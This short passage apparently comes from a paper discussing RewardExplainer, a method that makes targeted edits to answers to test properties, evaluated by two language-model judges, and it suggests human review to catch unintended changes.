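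*RewardExplainer* (2026) first checks whether a property applies to an answer and then limits the edit to the relevant passage. Two language models rate the edits in 50 pairs of answers on a scale from 1 to 10. One of the judges, GPT-5-mini, also wrote the edits, so it may miss its own mistakes. Developers could also show people a sample of edited pairs and ask them to describe every difference they notice. This would help catch unintended changes and might reveal a property missing from the list.
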